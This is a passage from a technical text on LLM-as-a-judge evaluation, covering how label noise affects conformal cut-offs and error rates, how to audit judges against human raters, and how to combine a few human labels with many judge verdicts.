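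Random flips do not change the correct ranking, because q rises with p as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. They do narrow the range of scores, so with 10% flips a well-fitted judge gives a perfect output only 0.9. Conformal p-values depend only on the order of the scores, so the narrower range does not affect them.

A judge with thousands of parameters can memorise the wrong labels along with the right ones, so the formula may understate how much label noise harms large judges. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, notes that even with the usual techniques against overfitting, networks trained on noisy labels are significantly less accurate than those trained on clean ones. Noise is therefore another reason to prefer a small judge when labels are scarce.

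Penso, who worked mainly on medical images, also found that calibration was more sensitive to label noise than training was. Calibration there usually means adjusting a classifier's confidence. For example, if a yes/no classifier is right 90% of the time and 20% of the labels are wrong, it will appear right only 74% of the time. Temperature scaling will then lower its confidence to match, even if its predictions stay the same.

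A simulation in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (Yu, Wei and Jing, 2026) suggests the same for cut-offs. They trained a four-class classifier on 8,000 labels, after replacing up to 20% of them with random classes, and added the same noise to the calibration labels. An ordinary selection method quickly lost power as the noise increased. A method that used the same classifier but corrected the calibration step remained powerful, so most of the loss came from calibration. Noise in the training labels would probably matter more if there were only a few hundred of them.

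### Fitting labels that lean one way

Suppose raters pass a share a of the bad outputs and reject a share b of the good ones. If these shares are the same for every kind of output, an output with probability p of being good is labeled "acceptable" with probability a + (1 − a − b)p. This rises with p as long as a + b is less than 1, so even quite lenient raters can teach a judge the right ranking.

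The ranking goes wrong when the errors depend on the output. Suppose raters accept 40% of bad answers that are long and confident but reject every bad answer that is short. A long, confident answer with a 50% chance of being good will be labeled "acceptable" 70% of the time, while a short answer with a 60% chance of being good will get that label 60% of the time. The judge will rank the long answer higher, and more labels from the same raters will not help. Word-overlap labels can cause the same problem if length affects them. Fixing it requires better labels, such as those from raters who check each claim against a source.

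### Random errors in the calibration labels

Three studies from 2026 randomly flipped calibration labels and left the test labels unchanged. All three took scores directly from a language model without fitting a judge, so their results concern only calibration.

**Choosing between two responses.** Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested prompted judges that pick the better of two responses. Such judges often favour a response because of its position. SCOPE therefore asks twice, swapping the order, and averages the two probabilities that response A is better. If the judge gives A 95% when it comes first and 35% when it comes second, the average is 65%, which is not far from a toss-up. If the figures are 95% and 93%, the average is 94%. SCOPE converts the average p̄ into an uncertainty score, the binary entropy:

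s = −p̄ ln p̄ − (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)

The score is 0.65 in the first case and 0.23 in the second, and its maximum is 0.69. SCOPE accepts verdicts with low scores. It chooses the loosest cut-off at which (1 + wrong accepted verdicts) / accepted verdicts is at most α on the calibration set. If α is 10%, 30 accepted verdicts can include at most two wrong ones.

Badshah and colleagues claim that this rule always keeps the marginal FDR at or below α, but the proof has a gap. It treats the calibration items and a new item as interchangeable, although the rule sets the cut-off using only the calibration items. If a judge is wrong 20% of the time and its scores are random, its ten most confident calibration verdicts will all be right about 11% of the time. In those cases, SCOPE will accept some new verdicts, and 20% of them will be wrong. The scores in the experiments were informative, and with 1,000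 clean calibration labels the average error rate was between 9.8% and 10.0%.

**Filtering image descriptions.** *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) splits a model's description of an image into separate claims, asks the same model whether each is true, and drops those for which the probability of "yes" is too low. The noise test used 400 calibration images, with labels from GPT-4o. The method averages the share of false claims across descriptions, counting a description as error-free if no claims are left. To allow for sampling error, it requires this average to be at least 5.4 percentage points below the 10% target on the calibration set. It also tries many cut-offs, which weakens the formal guarantee to 17%.

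**Separate cut-offs for groups of questions.** A single cut-off can hide a high error rate on hard questions. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. After calibration, they raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half. Qwen3-4B then exceeded its 10% error target in 47% of trials with a single cut-off, and in none with a separate cut-off for each difficulty level.

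Their method arranges the groups in a tree, from all questions down to narrow categories. It accepts a cut-off for a group only if an upper confidence limit on the error rate is within the target. The method tests a new question against the cut-off for its narrowest group, then against those for wider groups if it fails. It splits the permitted 5% chance of a wrong certification among the groups. With five groups, each needs at least 44 answered questions, even if none is wrong, compared with 29 for a single cut-off. Qwen3-4B answered 47.8% of ordinary ARC questions with this method and 84.9% with a single cut-off. Splitting the 5% accounts for about 11 of the 37 points lost. Salem and colleagues attribute the rest to stricter cut-offs for the wider groups. The method sets those cut-offs using only the calibration questions that the narrower groups left unanswered, which tend to be harder.

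The next table shows how randomly flipping labels affected what each system accepted. For IntroConformal, it gives the share of descriptions with at least one claim left.

| System and test material | No flips | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE, Llama-3.1-70B, RewardBench | 93.3% | 64.6% | 13.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| SCOPE, Llama-3.1-70B, Chatbot Arena | 58.4% | 33.1% | 6.4% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
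| SCOPE, Qwen2.5-14B, MT-Bench | 50.6% | 46.7% | 13.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SCOPE, Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | 24.8% | 5.9% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| IntroConformal, LLaVA-1.5, everyday photographs | 75.0% | 46.5% | 32.2% | 22.9% | – |
| Salem and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, ARC Challenge | 84.9% | 56.6% | 8.5% | – | – |

The last row probably describes a single cut-off rather than the tree of groups. Its starting figure of 84.9%, error rate and rate of missed targets all match the single-cut-off results elsewhere in the paper.

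The average error rate never exceeded 10% and fell as the noise increased. Across four judges and three sets of comparisons, SCOPE's error rate was 4.6–5.6% with 5% of labels flipped and 0.3–2.2% with 10% flipped. With 20% flipped, none of these 12 combinations accepted more than 0.4% of verdicts. IntroConformal's error rate fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%, and Qwen3-4B's from 7.0% to 0.2%. Part of the fall may come from runs that accepted nothing and so made no errors. Runs varied widely around Qwen3-4B's average of 8.5%, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

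### Why a few flips do so much damage

Suppose 2% of a judge's top-scoring outputs are bad and 10% of the labels are flipped at random. Of every 1,000 outputs, 20 are bad, and 18 of those keep the label "unacceptable". The other 980 are good, but 98 of them get that label by mistake. So 116 outputs, or 11.6%, look bad, and the group appears to miss a target of at most 10% bad. Even a group with no bad outputs would look 10% bad. More calibration labels would only make the 11.6% estimate more precise, so any outputs the judge still accepts are accepted by chance.

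At lower noise levels, the flips amount to a stricter target. Outputs look no more than α bad only if the share that are truly bad is at most

(α − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ)

With a 10% target and 5% flips, this is 5.6%, which fits SCOPE's measured error rates of 4.6–5.6%. IntroConformal declines more gradually because empty descriptions count as error-free. If it empties two thirds of the descriptions and 10% of the remaining claims look false, the average error rate across all descriptions is about 3.3%.

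Flipped labels would hurt Conformal Alignment in the same way, because it also estimates the share of bad outputs from the calibration labels. The invented judge from the earlier power example had a limiting power of 85% when 80% of outputs were acceptable and the target was 10%. Its power would fall to 82% with 1% of the calibration labels flipped, 62% with 5%, 32% with 8%, and zero with 10%. If the target were 5%, its power would already be zero with 5% of the labels flipped.

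SCOPE also shows that the quality of calibration labels can matter much more than their number. Badshah and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller sets of clean labels. With Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, reducing the set from 1,000 labels to 200 lowered coverage from 54.8% to 49.9%, while keeping all 1,000 but flipping 50 lowered it to 14.7%. In all 12 combinations, 200 clean labels gave more coverage than 1,000 labels with 5% flipped. Even 50 clean labels did so in 11 of the 12, although results vary a lot between sets that small.

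A developer with a fixed budget should therefore collect one label per output for fitting, and take a majority vote of several labels per output for calibration. Suppose each rater is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of three is then wrong only 2.8% of the time. By the formula for fitting, 300 outputs with one label each are as useful as about 192 clean labels, while 100 outputs with three labels each are only as useful as 89. For calibration, the majority vote would raise the invented judge's power from zero to 75% at a 10% target, given enough outputs. This benefit depends on independent mistakes, because a majority vote does not remove a bias that all three raters share.

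### When the labels lean lenient

Salem and colleagues conclude that label noise makes their method more conservative, not less safe. Badshah and colleagues say abstaining more often is the desirable way to fail. Both conclusions are reasonable for randomly flipped labels, the only label noise they tested. Atabuzzaman and colleagues warn that systematic errors could instead make the cut-off too loose. Their test could not reveal this if GPT-4o were consistently biased, because GPT-4o also supplied the labels they treated as true.

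Lenient errors can easily push the error rate above its target. If raters pass a third of the bad outputs and never reject a good one, a batch that is 15% bad will look only 10% bad. With both kinds of error, the apparent share of bad outputs is

(1 − a)t + b(1 − t)

where t is the true share, a is the share of bad outputs that raters pass, and b is the share of good outputs that they reject. If the cut-off makes the apparent share equal to α, the true share will be above α only if

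a / b > (1 − α) / α

With a 10% target, a must be more than nine times b, because a borderline batch has nine good outputs for every bad one, so raters have nine times as many chances to make a harsh mistake as a lenient one. With a 5% target, a must be more than 19 times b.

This explains why conformal selection with a 10% target lost a lot of power in one of Yu and colleagues' simulations, even though bad items were labelled acceptable at four times the rate that good ones were labelled unacceptable (up to 25% versus up to 6.25%). By the formula, the true error rate at the highest noise level would settle at about 5.5%, well below the target. Raters who err in both directions can therefore make a judge too cautious even if they are lenient overall.

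That is not much reassurance, because the errors that matter are those among the judge's top-scoring outputs. Bad answers that score highly are often fluent and plausible, so raters are likely to miss more of them, while few raters will reject a good answer of the same kind. If raters pass 30% of the bad answers in this group and reject 1% of the good ones, then when they reject 10% of a batch, about 13% of it is bad.

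Yu and colleagues also tested labels on a continuous scale, where an item is acceptable if its true value is above a threshold. They corrupted 1,000 calibration values with random errors that had a standard deviation of 0.5, and averaged the results over 500 runs. When the errors averaged +0.5, making items look better than they were, the FDR rose well above its target. When the errors averaged zero, power fell by more than 20%.

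To see why, suppose the true ratings of a group of high-scoring outputs are normally distributed, with an average one point above the acceptance threshold and a standard deviation of 0.7. About 8% of these outputs are truly below the threshold. Errors that average zero spread the ratings out, so about 12% appear to be below it and the judge is too cautious. Errors that average +0.5 also shift the ratings upwards, so only about 4% appear to be below it and the judge is too permissive.

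Their first theorem gives an upper limit on the FDR of conformal selection with noisy labels as the calibration set grows:

FDR ≤ m × E[G(αR/m) / R]

Here m is the number of new outputs, and R is the number the procedure would accept if one output had a p-value of zero. In the version used in the experiments, if x is the share of all items that score above some cut-off and are labelled "unacceptable", G(x) is the share that score above the same cut-off and really are unacceptable. With correct labels, G(x) = x and the limit is α, as in the clean-label theorem. Lenient labels can make G(x) larger than x, which raises the limit above α. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it does not prove that the FDR will exceed its target, but the simulation shows that it can.

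A second result proves that the FDR stays strictly below a sufficiently low target when errors are symmetric around zero and true values have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution around their expected level. A further theorem and proposition cover accepting a classifier's predictions when yes/no labels are flipped at random. If a share θ of predictions is wrong and a share θ̃ appears wrong, a target of α keeps the FDR below αθ/θ̃, as long as the classifier is usually more confident when it is right. For example, if 20% of predictions are wrong and 10% of labels are flipped, 26% of predictions appear wrong, so a 10% target keeps the FDR below 7.7%.

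### Correcting for known errors

Robust Conformalized Selection (RCS), the correction that Yu and colleagues propose, gives each calibration item labelled "unacceptable" a weight:

w(x) = P(truly unacceptable | x) / P(labelled unacceptable | x)

If an output has a 2% chance of being bad and 10% of labels are flipped at random, the weight is 0.02/0.116, or 0.17. Among 100 such outputs, about 11.6 have the label "unacceptable", and their weights add up to 2, the correct number of bad outputs. RCS uses these totals to estimate the share of bad outputs above each cut-off, then picks the loosest cut-off at which the estimate is within the target.

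Yu and colleagues prove that RCS keeps the FDR within its target as both the calibration set and the batch of new outputs grow without limit. It also reaches the highest power possible for the given score. Both results require the weights to be correct and bounded, though FDR control also holds for weights estimated from separate data if the estimates approach the correct values. The clean-label theorem holds for any number of labels, but these results hold only in the limit and so give no guarantee for 300 labels.

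To use RCS, a developer needs to know how often raters pass bad outputs and how often they reject good ones. The simplest version assumes these rates are the same for all outputs. When labels were deliberately scrambled to protect privacy, the rates are known exactly. Otherwise, the developer can estimate them from items that have both an ordinary label and a trustworthy one. Yu and colleagues used 500 such items in the simulation with four-to-one errors, and RCS had more power than ordinary conformal selection. The gain was larger when the errors leaned towards rejecting good items.

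The weights also require the probability that each output is acceptable, which normally comes from a fitted model, so the FDR control depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose the model gives a group of outputs a 2% chance of being bad when the true figure is 6%. If 10% of the labels are flipped, 14.8% of the outputs will be labelled "unacceptable", and the weight of 0.17 will turn this into an estimate of about 2.6%.

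For purely random flips, a simpler version avoids the problem by relaxing the target for the apparent error rate to ρ + (1 − 2ρ)α. With a 10% target and 10% flips, the judge may accept a batch in which 18% of the outputs are labeled bad, because that is the expected share when 10% are truly bad. If raters pass a constant fraction a of bad outputs and reject a constant fraction b of good ones, the target becomes b + (1 − a − b)α. For example, if they pass a third of the bad outputs and reject no good ones, a 10% target becomes 6.7%.

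Overestimating random noise can let through too many bad outputs, while underestimating it only reduces power. If a developer assumes that 15% of labels are flipped when the true rate is 10%, the relaxed target will be 22%, and 15% of the accepted outputs can be bad. In a simulation with 10% of labels replaced at random, Yu and colleagues assumed rates as low as 5%, and the FDR stayed within its target. Because underestimating is safer, they also tested a version that uses the lower end of a confidence interval for the noise rate. With lenient raters, it is safer to overestimate the leniency, because assuming too little leaves the cut-off too loose.

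They also tried RCS on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs labelled by online workers, with a 5% target. All the methods met the target. RCS had more power than the uncorrected method, although it assumed random errors and the workers' mistakes may have followed a different pattern. Those mistakes seem to have made the uncorrected method too cautious, as random flips do. But the photographs belong to ten classes, so a worker's mistake hides a classifier's mistake only if both choose the same wrong class. When raters give yes/no verdicts on answers, every bad answer they pass hides a mistake, so lenient raters are a greater risk there than this test suggests.

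## Audits against human raters, and how many labels a check needs

### Human disagreement as a ceiling

If 60 of 100 people would accept an answer and 40 would reject it, a judge that gives one verdict can agree with at most 60 of them. An audit that compares the judge with one randomly chosen rater per item will therefore record errors for even the best possible judge. In the answer-equivalence data of Bulian and colleagues, two raters agreed 92% of the time, so a judge could match a single rater at most about 92–96% of the time. The limit is near 92% if the disagreement comes from a few answers that split raters evenly, and near 96% if it comes from occasional dissent on many answers.

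A judge can also agree with people more often than people agree with each other. When raters split 60/40 on an output, two random raters agree 52% of the time, while a judge that always gives the majority verdict agrees with a random rater 60% of the time. So beating the human agreement rate doesn't prove that a judge is better than a careful person.

### What a panel of 32 judges is worth

Developers sometimes use several prompted judges, hoping their errors will cancel out. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tests this on 3,000 items from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per item. In two of its tasks, MNLI-m and SNLI, people decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, αNLI, they choose the more likely of two explanations.

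The main measure compares the panel's label shares with people's. Suppose people split 60/30/10 between three labels and all 32 judges choose the most popular one. The panel's squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. A random sample of m people has an expected squared error of (1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²)/m = 0.54/m, which equals 0.26 when m is about 2.1, so the panel's label shares on this item are about as accurate as those from a random sample of two people.

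| Task | Chance that two people disagree | People the panel is worth | Projection for unlimited judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI-m | 45% | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| SNLI | 34% | 3.8 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| αNLI | 17% | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

The last column estimates how many independent voters the panel is equivalent to, based only on whether each judge matched the most common human label. The panel did badly on both measures because the judges made similar mistakes. Averaging 32 judges left 34–44% of the variation in their errors, compared with the roughly 3% that would have remained if the errors had been unrelated. On 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 was equivalent to only 1.5 people.

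These results show that adding more judges of the same kind achieves very little, but not that the panel's majority verdict is as unreliable as that of two or three random people. This is because the first measure penalizes judges that predict the majority verdict. In the example above, the panel chose the most popular label and was still rated as equivalent to only two people.

Choosing the judges for variety helped a little. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of them with weaker judges that made different errors. This raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose the replacements using the same items on which they measured this gain, so the gain on new items would probably be smaller.

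### Clearer rubrics and more agreement between judges

When judges disagree, the grading instructions may be ambiguous, and rewriting them seems like a way to improve the judges without collecting labels. In October 2026, Han and Kim tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They divided the rubrics of three datasets into 75 small criteria and identified the ones the judges disagreed on most often. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote these criteria after seeing the disputed outputs and the judges' reasons, but no human labels. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of criteria drawn at random from the rest.

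On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement between the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.58 to 0.65. Rewriting the control criteria left it at 0.57. The judges' agreement with the experts (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation) changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021. There was no sign of improvement, though a small one is still possible.

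Neither kind of agreement clearly changed on the other two datasets, one of medical conversations and one of chat dialogues. The medical test was weak because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the items.

Han and Kim's explanation is that an editor without labels can't tell which reading of an ambiguous criterion the human raters had in mind. If it picks a different one, the judges will agree on the wrong reading. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between judges to find the ambiguous criteria and a small set of human labels to decide what those criteria should mean.

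### One label on many items, or several on fewer

A team with a budget of 600 labels can label 600 outputs once or 200 outputs three times. For finding the better of two judges, one label per output is usually best. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved this for yes/no classifiers with a large enough budget. They also searched more than four billion combinations of settings numerically, and single labels were consistently best.

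Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time and one judge is truly 5 points more accurate than the other. With one label per item, the judges will appear only 3 points apart, because wrong labels multiply the difference by 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A majority vote of three raters is right 89.6% of the time, so the judges will appear about 4 points apart. Voting makes the measured difference 1.32 times as large, but labeling three times as many items once each would make the random error 1.73 times smaller. With three raters, voting can never increase the measured difference by more than a factor of 1.5, however unreliable the raters are.

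The theorem can fail if the raters' mistakes favour the worse judge, or if the outputs are expensive to obtain. It also covers only comparisons between judges. Raters' random mistakes lower a judge's measured accuracy, and labelling more outputs with one label per output will not correct that. This is why majority votes helped so much with a calibration cut-off, which depends on an absolute error rate.

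The evidence on how to label training data is mixed. In earlier experiments that Dorner and Hardt review, several labels per item worked better for some decision-tree methods when labels were very noisy, but single labels on more items worked better for fine-tuning language models with realistic noise.

Several labels per item are necessary when disagreement among the raters matters. When Li and colleagues remeasured how varied the judges' errors were using only five of the 100 human labels per item, the result on SNLI fell from 6.5 to 4.4. If the five raters are unrepresentative, all the judges appear to make the same mistake, so the judges seemed more alike than they were. A reasonable compromise for most audits is to label every output once and a random hundred or so twice, which gives a rough estimate of how often the raters disagree.

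### Margins for an agreement rate

If a judge agrees with the raters on a share a of n randomly chosen outputs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

The table applies this to a judge with 90% agreement. The last column assumes that 10% of the outputs are bad and that the judge catches 80% of those.

| Test labels | Margin for overall agreement | Bad outputs in the test | Margin for the share of bad outputs caught |
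|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | 10 | ±25 points |
| 400 | ±2.9 points | 40 | ±12 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | 100 | ±8 points |

A margin of 1 point would take about 3,500 labels. Four hundred are enough to tell a judge with 90% agreement from one with 80%, but they give little information about how well a judge catches bad outputs. The formula is also unreliable when there are very few errors. If a judge makes no mistakes on 100 outputs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

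It is better to compare two judges on the same outputs. If each agrees with the raters 90% of the time, testing them on separate sets of 400 outputs gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for the difference between them. Testing both on the same 400 reduces the margin to about 2.8 points if exactly one judge is right on 8% of the outputs.

In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues derive a bound on the number of labels needed to estimate how well a judge's ratings on a scale correlate with those of human raters. They also found that grouping similar items and choosing which to label from across the groups reduced the estimate's error.

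*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with human raters on 90% of a model's outputs can still put the model's pass rate up to 10 points too high or too low. For example, when 800 of 1,000 outputs are acceptable, a judge that makes 100 mistakes will report a pass rate of 90% if all of them are wrongful acceptances, or 70% if all are wrongful rejections. Such a judge could therefore rank two models in the wrong order even if their true pass rates were almost 20 points apart.

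This can happen when a judge marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Suppose two models correctly answer every yes/no question that the judge does, plus some that it gets wrong. The better model differs from the judge on more questions, so it gets the lower mark. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Llama-3-70B answered 79% of them correctly, but as a judge it ranked the ten best models in a very different order from the true one.

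### Correcting a judge's pass rate

To correct a judge's pass rate, a developer can reverse the equation that Jain and colleagues used for feedback on student programs. This requires the judge's sensitivity, the share of acceptable outputs that it accepts, and its specificity, the share of unacceptable outputs that it rejects:

true pass rate = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

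Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and accepts 60% of a model's outputs. The corrected pass rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%. The judge overestimated the pass rate because it accepted 30% of the bad outputs and rejected only 10% of the good ones.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for this estimate that allows for errors in the measured sensitivity and specificity as well as in the share accepted. They tested it on six models' win rates in Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random tenth of the human votes for calibration. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

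The labels might be more useful if people graded a random sample of the outputs directly. With 200 labels and a true pass rate of 50%, direct grading has a margin of error of 6.9 points. Using the labels to measure the judge above on 100 good and 100 bad outputs instead gives a margin of 8.9 points, even with unlimited judge verdicts. For a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, the margin would be 3.4 points.

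Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better than direct grading. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and there are many labels, both must be above about 85%. At 90%, the judge helps only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. At 95%, the range is 6% to 94%. The same judge can therefore help in testing a mediocre model but not in testing a very good one.

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier dataset. Chatbot Arena treats each user's vote as the correct answer, so some of the judges' apparent errors are probably disagreements between users that no judge could have predicted.

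### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few human labels with many judge verdicts. It takes the judge's pass rate on all the outputs and adds the average gap between people and the judge on the labelled ones:

estimate = judge's pass rate on unlabelled outputs + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate on labelled outputs)

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of the 7,500 unchecked trivia answers. On the 500 checked ones, people accept 76% and the judge accepts 81%. The judge's rate is 5 points too high there, so we subtract 5 points from 80% and estimate that people would accept 75%. If people and the judge disagree on 10% of the checked answers, the margin of error is about 2.9 points, compared with 3.7 for the 500 labels alone.

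The gain comes from the gap varying less from answer to answer than the human verdicts do. With a poor judge, the gap varies more and the estimate gets worse. A refined version prevents this by taking a weighted average of this estimate and the plain human pass rate, giving the human rate more weight when the judge is poor. In the example, the best weighting reduces the margin to 2.7 points. Direct grading would need about 950 labels to achieve the same margin.

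Both methods can go wrong if the labelled outputs differ from the new ones, but in different ways. If 75% of the labelled outputs are acceptable, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 will accept exactly 75% of them, so prediction-powered inference will make no correction. If only 50% of the new outputs are acceptable, the judge will accept 60% of them, and prediction-powered inference will leave the estimate at 60%. The correction from sensitivity and specificity gives the right answer, 50%.

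That correction assumes that the judge's two error rates stay the same, but they may change if a new model's mistakes are harder to spot. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and includes a version that allows the rates to differ between groups of outputs.

### How many human reviews are needed

If the correlation between the judge's verdicts and human verdicts is ρ, a large supply of judge verdicts can replace a share ρ² of the human labels without loss of precision. At a correlation of 0.5, that is only a quarter of the labels.

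Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured this saving for people's choices between two models' responses. An off-the-shelf judge saved up to 12.2% of the labels. Fine-tuning a judge on existing human votes about other models raised the maximum to 24.8%. The second figure doesn't count the labels used for fine-tuning, so it overstates the saving for a developer who would have to collect them first.

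Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this relationship into a formula for planning a study. If direct grading would take n* reviews, and the judge will rate N outputs, the number of human reviews needed is

n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²))

Here R² is the squared correlation, usually estimated from a pilot study. The table gives the results for a study that would otherwise need 200 reviews. The first two rows use the largest savings that Zhou and colleagues found.

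| R² | Reviews needed with 2,000 judge ratings | Minimum with unlimited judge ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.122 | 178 | 176 |
| 0.248 | 155 | 151 |
| 0.5 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 60 |

Kim uses the last row as an example, but an R² of 0.7 requires a correlation of 0.84. A pilot that overestimates R² will also lead to too few reviews. If the true R² is 0.5, then 65 reviews and 2,000 judge ratings are only as precise as 126 direct reviews.

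Reviewing a larger share of the outputs on which the judge is unreliable slightly reduces the total number of reviews needed. In another of Kim's examples, the judge rates two groups of 500 outputs, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The best plan reviews 33 outputs from the first group and 61 from the second, for a total of 94. By the same formula, reviewing both groups at the same rate would take about 101 reviews. A badly chosen split could take 195, so equal rates are a safe choice when the two R² values are uncertain.

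### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge can save at most half the human labels if it is no more accurate than the model it grades. The proof assumes that the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true pass rate. The limit applies to every unbiased method that uses yes/no verdicts on randomly chosen outputs, no matter how many verdicts the judge supplies.

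The reason is that a good model makes few mistakes, and a judge of similar ability makes at least as many. Suppose 950 of a model's 1,000 answers are acceptable. Each judge in the next table is wrong about 50 answers, so all three have 95% agreement.

| Judge | Bad answers rejected, out of 50 | Good answers rejected, out of 950 | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% |
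| Makes both kinds of mistake equally | 25 | 25 | 22% |
| Catches every bad answer | 50 | 50 | 47% |

Even the best of these judges rejects as many good answers as bad ones, so people still have to find out how many of its rejections are right. A developer cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether a judge will save nearly half the labels or none.

In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, the possible saving in labels was often well below half. With yes/no verdicts, it exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead consistently increased the saving, but Llama-3.1-405B still could not save half the labels when grading the stronger Claude 3.5. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem also applies to newer ones.

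The usual limit, where a judge makes each label worth at most two, doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. A judge that makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the model can make each label worth up to ten. Reference answers can give a judge this kind of advantage, and so can training a specialised judge on a large set of labels. A strong prompted judge that marks short factual answers against references, with 98–99% agreement, could therefore save most of the labels needed to test a model that is often wrong.

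Even a large number of verdicts from a weak judge adds little. In *The RAT* (2026), von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues estimated how often Apertus 8B, a small open model, answered HotpotQA questions correctly with the help of retrieved documents. With 200 labelled answers, the 95% interval was 12.5 points wide. Adding 500 verdicts from GPT-4o-mini narrowed it to 11.8 points, and 5,000 narrowed it to 11.5. The average error stayed at about 2.3 points.

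GPT-4o-mini accepted 88% of the correct answers but also 43% of the wrong ones, and about 30% of all the answers were correct. These figures imply a squared correlation of about 0.17 between the judge's verdicts and correctness. Even an unlimited number of its verdicts would therefore have narrowed the interval only to about 11.3 points, which is little narrower than it already was.

The judge may have been better than these figures suggest. Von Däniken and colleagues describe the 200 labels as human, but an answer counted as correct only if it matched a written reference exactly, including capitalization. Some of the "wrong" answers that GPT-4o-mini accepted were probably correct but worded differently. With real human verdicts, the judge's correlation might have been higher and the extra verdicts more useful.

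### Estimating an average and ruling on single outputs

If an estimated 75% of answers are acceptable, the staff can expect about 1,900 bad ones among the 7,500 they have not checked, but they can't tell from the estimate which ones are bad. Even if the judge makes many mistakes, the staff can estimate the average accurately as long as they know the net effect of those mistakes. Correcting the average still leaves the individual verdicts wrong. For example, a judge that wrongly accepts 200 outputs and wrongly rejects 200 others gets the pass rate exactly right, although 400 of its verdicts are wrong.

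To estimate an average, a developer uses labels to measure the judge's bias, and the number needed depends on the margin of error the developer wants. The number of outputs hardly matters, so 500 labels give almost the same margin for 7,500 answers as for 7.5 million. To judge single outputs, the developer uses labels to train the judge to rank good outputs above bad ones, and then to set a cut-off that keeps the false discovery rate low. Learning a difficult ranking may take thousands of labels, even if a few hundred would be enough to estimate the pass rate.

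For an average, the labelled outputs must also be a random sample, or at least have known probabilities of selection. One set of labels can still serve both purposes if the developer keeps the fitting labels out of the correction. A judge that has memorised its 500 fitting labels will match the human labels on those outputs, so prediction-powered inference would apply no correction. Randomly chosen calibration labels can set the cut-off and also correct the average, provided the correction uses the judge's scores and not the verdicts produced by that cut-off.
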